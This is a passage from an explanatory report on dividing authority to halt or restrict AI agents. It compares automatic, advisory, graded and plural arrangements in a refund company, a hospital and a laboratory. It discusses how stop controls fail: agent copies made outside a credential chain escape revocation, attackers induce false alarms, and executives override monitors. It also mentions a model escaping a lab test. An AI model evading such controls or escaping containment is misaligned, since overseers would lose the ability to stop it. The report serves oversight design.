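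Perez quotes a similar idea from a recital of the EU's AI Act, that the person overseeing a high-risk system should be able to decide "if, when and how to intervene". But the recital does not forbid automatic stops, and it also calls for built-in limits that the system cannot override.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that human involvement is important where wrong decisions can do serious harm, as in finance, healthcare and policing, but that it is often impractical because decisions come too quickly. It also says that automation bias makes people a weaker check.

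### The graded division

A graded division sets each holder's authority according to how much harm a mistake could do. It assumes that the monitor's modes do little harm and can be reversed, and that someone can decide what to do next before the mild restriction causes serious harm.

Dai and colleagues propose a similar approach based on operations research, the mathematical study of how to run complex organisations. They link each warning signal to a trigger, an action and a holder of authority. A serious breach of a limit narrows what the agents may do. If breaches persist, the system returns to a conservative policy. If the risk remains high, a person must authorise further commitments.

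In Dai and colleagues' supply-chain example, agents decide how much stock to order. If deliveries slip or orders swing wildly, the system falls back on a simple rule that tops stock up to a fixed level. If the trouble persists, a person must approve orders under a table of authority the company wrote beforehand. They present a design, not results from a company that has used it, and they don't distinguish operators from executives.

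*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that maintain computer systems. A circuit breaker opens and hands the problem to a person if an agent repeatedly fails to repair the same thing, or if a change does not improve the reading that prompted it. This trigger is useful because it doesn't depend on knowing why the repairs are failing.

### The plural division

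No single party controls every place where an agent system can be halted, so Perez argues for "plural interruptibility". The law would require each firm that controls one of these places to maintain a working way to stop the agents and to use it when ordered. One party could hold the authority and another the means. For example, a regulator might give the order and a cloud company carry it out.

Perez would let the responsible agency, in an emergency, order cloud companies, model hosts, and gateways that carry agents' requests to interrupt a specified activity. The order would have to give reasons, limit disruption to other users, and state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they are met. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. Everyone whose cooperation is needed to stop the activity would agree to a binding plan before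 deployment. Perez found no current law that gives anyone this power over such infrastructure.

Dividing the authority among several holders assumes that they will notice trouble and that a partial stop is better than none. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests a way to extend a partial stop. When a company revokes an agent's authority, the credentials of every sub-agent working under it would also become invalid. A copy of an agent made outside this chain would escape the revocation. Organisations that follow the scheme would refuse to deal with the copy, but others could still do business with it.

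### Five hard cases

| Division | Nobody answers at 3 a.m. | Alarms that may be induced | Slow drift | An executive orders staff to continue | A task that is dangerous to abandon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Limits the loss | An attacker can close the service | Nothing triggers it | The executive can keep restoring | May halt at the worst moment |
| Advisory | Losses continue all night | The operator may dismiss a real alarm | Depends on somebody noticing | The operator may obey | Works if the operator knows the task |
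| Graded | Limits the loss | Keeps the loss small | Needs random checks | Limits the loss | Waiting for approval may do harm |
| Plural | Depends on an outsider noticing | Gives attackers more people to deceive | Offers more chances to notice | Outsiders can still act | Uncoordinated stops may do harm |

### Nobody answers at 3 a.m.

Suppose that at 3 a.m. a bad instruction starts making every refund too large, and nobody at the company responds until 7. Under an advisory division, the alarm goes unanswered for four hours and the company loses $7.2 million.

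Under an automatic or graded division, the monitor reacts within a minute and the loss is about $30,000. The graded division works even though it lets the monitor impose only supervised mode, because no reviewers are on duty to release payments, so supervised mode stops them as a halt would. The graded division would fail if the program treated an unanswered request as approved.

The result of the plural division depends on what outsiders can see. The payment service might notice nothing odd about the total and learn of the fault only when customers' banks asked questions. If that took 40 minutes, the company would lose $1.2 million. But an outside holder of the authority can act even if the company's own monitor has crashed, much as Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents by itself.

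### Alarms in the busiest hour

Suppose the monitor raises twelve alarms in the busiest hour of the year, and somebody may be causing them deliberately. If each alarm automatically shuts the agents down and staff restart them each time, twelve false alarms cost $240,000. Under this division of authority, staff can restore the service but can't prevent the next shutdown, so whoever causes the alarms effectively decides when the company is open.

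An advisory division of authority denies the attacker that power but creates another weakness. If twelve alarms arrive in an hour and the operator spends five minutes on each, they take up the whole hour. After eleven false alarms, the operator may dismiss the twelfth, and the attacker would begin the real fraud then.

Under the graded division, twelve false trips into supervised mode cost $6,000. The operator can leave that mode on while looking for the source, though customers will wait longer. The graded division therefore handles this case best.

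Dividing the authority among several holders makes false stops more likely. If five holders each have a 2% chance of wrongly stopping their part in a busy hour, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. Restarting is also harder. If each holder independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to restart within an hour, the chance that all five do is 59%. Perez also warns that every additional holder is another person an attacker can impersonate, so each stop command needs authentication that does not depend on the agents.

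### Slow drift

*A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a framework for using AI agents in power systems, predicts that agents' memories will gradually create working practices that nobody approved and that never trigger an alarm. For example, refund agents might remember that staff once waived the receipt requirement for a loyal customer, and slowly begin waiving it for everybody.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that kill switches will work well for agents in novel situations, and an automatic trigger may miss a gradual rise in errors. If the share of wrong refunds again starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, a monitor that compares each day with the day before will detect only a tiny change. A monitor that compares each day with a fixed starting point will detect a rise of a full percentage point by the eleventh day, provided it can identify which refunds are wrong.

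The advisory and graded divisions face the same difficulty, but in both a person may act on a suspicion. A plural division adds banks and other outsiders who may spot patterns the company misses. Still, if the wrong refunds are spread evenly across 50 banks, each bank sees only a fiftieth of them. Perez proposes that organisations using high-risk systems report serious incidents to the regulator and the provider at the same time. If these organisations supplied credible evidence, the regulator would also have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

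However it divides the authority, the refund company can protect itself by making the agents' permissions expire every week unless staff check 300 random refunds. On the seventh day, when 0.7% of refunds are wrong, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one wrong refund. The company would have lost about $1.2 million by then, compared with $9 million by the twentieth day. A single error justifies taking a larger sample but not shutting down, because a sample at the original error rate would include at least one about a quarter of the time.

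### An executive says to continue

Suppose every refund is wrong and the sales director orders the operator to keep the agents running for another hour. If the operator obeys under an advisory division of authority, the company loses $1.8 million.

The automatic division lets people, including the director, restore the agents, so it is less safe than it looks. If the director switches them back on every five minutes and the monitor takes a minute to trip each time, the company loses $360,000 in the hour. An automatic trigger therefore needs strict rules on restoring the agents to stop a determined executive from defeating it.

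In a graded division, the monitor switches the agents to supervised mode before anyone consults the director. Careless reviewers could release $15,000 in payments in the 15 minutes before a timer removes the agents' permission to pay. The finance director controls the alarm limit because the director could otherwise weaken the arrangement in advance by raising it.

Dividing the authority among several parties resists pressure best because the payment service's staff don't work for the director. But they may be reluctant to offend a customer, and an outsider may refuse to restart even when the executive has a good reason to continue.

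### A task that is dangerous to abandon

Suppose agents are moving a district's electricity supply from one line to another, and have disconnected the old line but not yet connected the new one. A monitor that halts the agents at this point leaves the district without power. Zhang and colleagues warn that a plan can end in a safe arrangement but pass through an unsafe one on the way.

According to Tallam, a simple block is enough only until an action takes effect outside the system. After that, somebody or something has to compensate for what the agents have already done. An automatic division of authority fails at that stage unless engineers have marked the safe stopping points beforehand.

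Supervised mode can be dangerous too, because the district stays without power until somebody approves the next step. A mode that does little harm between tasks may do serious harm in the middle of one, so a graded division must consider when the switch happens as well as which mode is chosen. Under an advisory division, an operator who knows the network could order the agents to finish, so this is the one case where that division may do best.

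Dividing the authority among several parties without a shared plan could make matters worse. If one company revokes the agents' credentials while another tries to reverse the last step, the reversal may fail because it needs those credentials. A separate, simple program should therefore hold its own credentials for finishing or undoing the task.

Avoiding half-finished tasks is better still. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends writing changes in two phases, so that an agent prepares a change and a separate step puts it into effect. Perez would similarly let the law require a delay before certain actions become final, for example by holding transfers before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. Neither method works for electricity, which stops flowing at once. A power network's operator should let agents start only switching tasks that conventional controls can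 finish.

### Who holds which power at the refund company

The refund company should start with the graded division because it keeps losses small in most of these cases. The company should also give one outside party the authority to shift the system into degraded modes, in case its own controls fail.

| Mode | Trigger | Veto | Threshold | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised mode | Any monitor or employee; a timer if the monitor goes silent | Nobody | Finance director; the operator may lower a limit | Operator |
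| Fallback mode, with read-only access | Operator; a timer after 15 minutes; the payment service if refunds pass $75,000 a minute | Nobody | Finance director | Operator and finance manager, to supervised mode |
| Shutdown mode, up to 24 hours | Operator or deputy; a timer after four hours | Nobody | Finance director | An executive without a sales target, to supervised mode |
| Shutdown mode, beyond 24 hours | Executive | Board of directors | Board of directors | An executive without a sales target, to supervised mode |

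*Triggers.* Anyone may impose supervised mode because a mistake costs only $500. Read-only access costs about $2,000 an hour and prevents careless reviewers from releasing up to $60,000, so it is worthwhile when the chance of a serious fault is above 3.2%. The monitor can't impose read-only access by itself because its alarms are right only 1.9% of the time.

The timer can, because an alarm still unexplained after 15 minutes is more likely to be real than a new one. Suppose the operator clears nine out of ten false alarms in that time but never clears a real one. Out of 1,000 alarms, 19 real ones and about 98 false ones remain, which raises the chance of a real fault from 1.9% to 16%. If the monitor and the timer both fail, the payment service's limit gives the company some protection against a surge.

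As long as read-only access works, shutting the agents down prevents no further payments, and a needless shutdown costs $20,000. The operator should therefore shut them down only if there is a sign that they can get around the restriction, or if the operator has lost control. After four hours without a decision, probably nobody is watching for such a sign. If an unnoticed failure would cost $1.8 million over the next hour, a shutdown is worthwhile when the chance of that failure is above 1.1%, so the timer shuts the agents down. Once they are off, waiting for an executive to decide on a longer closure puts no more money at risk.

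A veto over supervised mode could save the company at most $500 by preventing a false trip, but it could cost $30,000 for each minute it blocked a necessary one. A veto over read-only access or a shutdown could save a few thousand dollars but leave a fault running. A veto over a long closure is easier to justify, because each day of closure leaves more than 835,000 customers waiting, and no payments go out while the board considers it.

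*Thresholds.* Raising the alarm limit from $45,000 to $65,000 would let a gang take up to $20,000 more a minute, or $1.2 million more an hour. Lowering it risks more false trips, which cost $500 each. The operator may therefore lower the limit alone for one shift, but raising it requires the finance director and a second person. The finance director also sets the conditions for read-only access and short shutdowns, so that the person who gains from sales doesn't also decide when to restrict the system. The board sets the conditions for a long closure because its costs reach every department.

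The operator may end supervised mode after finding the cause of the fault, because ending it too early costs about $30,000 if the monitor catches the fault within a minute. Read-only access and shutdown usually follow stronger evidence of a fault, so a second person must approve ending read-only access, and an executive must approve bringing the system out of shutdown.

### A hospital and a laboratory

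The costs of error are very different in a hospital where agents check medication orders and propose changes. If a needless shutdown would harm patients as much as a real fault, then by the same rule a shutdown is worthwhile only when a fault is more than 50% likely, so no ordinary alarm could justify one.

At a laboratory testing a new model, stopping usually costs little. If a false shutdown wastes $5,000 of computing time and an escape would cost outsiders $10 million, the laboratory should stop whenever the chance of an escape is above about 0.05%.

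| Power | Hospital agents | Laboratory agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A monitor may block changes to orders; only the nurse in charge may shut everything down | A monitor may impose any mode |
| Veto | A doctor may bypass a restriction for one patient, on the record | Nobody |
| Threshold | Doctors, pharmacists and engineers together | Safety staff who do not report to the head of the test |
| Restore | The nurse in charge may restore access to charts at once; a pharmacist and an engineer must approve changes to orders | Safety staff, after somebody outside the test team has checked the containment |

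In the hospital, a monitor may block the agents from making changes because they can still show doctors the charts. Khan and colleagues suggest isolating only the suspect tool or data source, so a fault in one drug database doesn't have to shut down the others. Dai and colleagues would rather use statistics to track the mix of patients and the accuracy of predictions than rely on a second AI model to check the first. A doctor can bypass a restriction only for a single patient, because a general bypass would expose everyone to the fault. Clinicians should help set the thresholds because false alarms and missed faults can both injure people.

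The laboratory case comes closest to justifying purely automatic authority, because staff may let a test continue after an alert, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2026. The program that halts the agents should first save their messages and memory, if it can do so without leaving them connected. The laboratory must also stop every version of the model, and people who want the test results shouldn't be able to restart the model on their own.

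### What every division needs

Every holder needs a named deputy. If the operator and deputy are each unreachable 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are unreachable at once 1% of the time. But if they share a telephone network that fails 3% of the time, both are unreachable at least 3% of the time. The deputy should therefore work at another site and have another way to receive calls.

The company must also decide what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for governing agents while they work, describes a bank transfer that needs a manager's approval within 60 seconds. If none arrives, the system may treat the transfer as a violation and escalate it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* adds that each approval should apply to one exact action and then expire, so an agent can't reuse it for a larger payment. Perez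 discusses a more drastic proposal, in which the processors themselves would stop working unless somebody regularly renewed their authorisation.

A lack of response shouldn't always count as a refusal, though. Under Perez's proposal, a government's emergency order would lapse unless officials renewed it, because a forgotten order could otherwise keep a company closed indefinitely. At the refund company, an unanswered request should leave the payment on hold, since a late refund does less harm than a wrong one. A hospital has to set the default separately for each kind of action, because withholding a drug can be as dangerous as giving it.

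Each use of authority needs a record of who acted, what they knew and why they acted. Zhang and colleagues would also preserve the agent's inputs, the documents it retrieved and the model version, so that investigators can reconstruct its decision. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a customer can't effectively challenge an action without a way to identify it. The refund company should therefore give a reference number to every customer whose payment it holds. It should also record every time someone considered a stop and decided against it.

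Drills should test whether people can do the agents' work as well as whether they can stop the agents. Zhang and colleagues recommend regularly withdrawing the agents from a power system and measuring whether staff can take over in time. They argue that staff lose this skill while everything runs well, and that the loss won't show up in the agents' performance figures.

The refund company's 20 staff can't handle 600 claims a minute, so the company has to decide which claims matter most. If 3% come from customers in financial difficulty, that is 18 a minute, which staff could just manage. Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain this kind of minimum service during an interruption. A drill would show whether the company's plan is realistic.

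Finally, the company should review false trips without punishing whoever caused them. Reviewers should ask whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, and whether a better signal would have prevented the mistake. Wang and colleagues designed part of their system to avoid halting legitimate work, reasoning that a false stop often does more harm than an occasional missed violation. That may be true of some bank transfers, but not of the refund company's supervised mode, where a false trip costs only as much as one second of wrong refunds.

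A record with no false trips also deserves a review. A monitor that gives a false alarm in 0.5% of normal hours should produce about 44 in a year of continuous operation. If the company records none, somebody has probably raised the limit, disconnected the monitor or stopped reporting the alarms.
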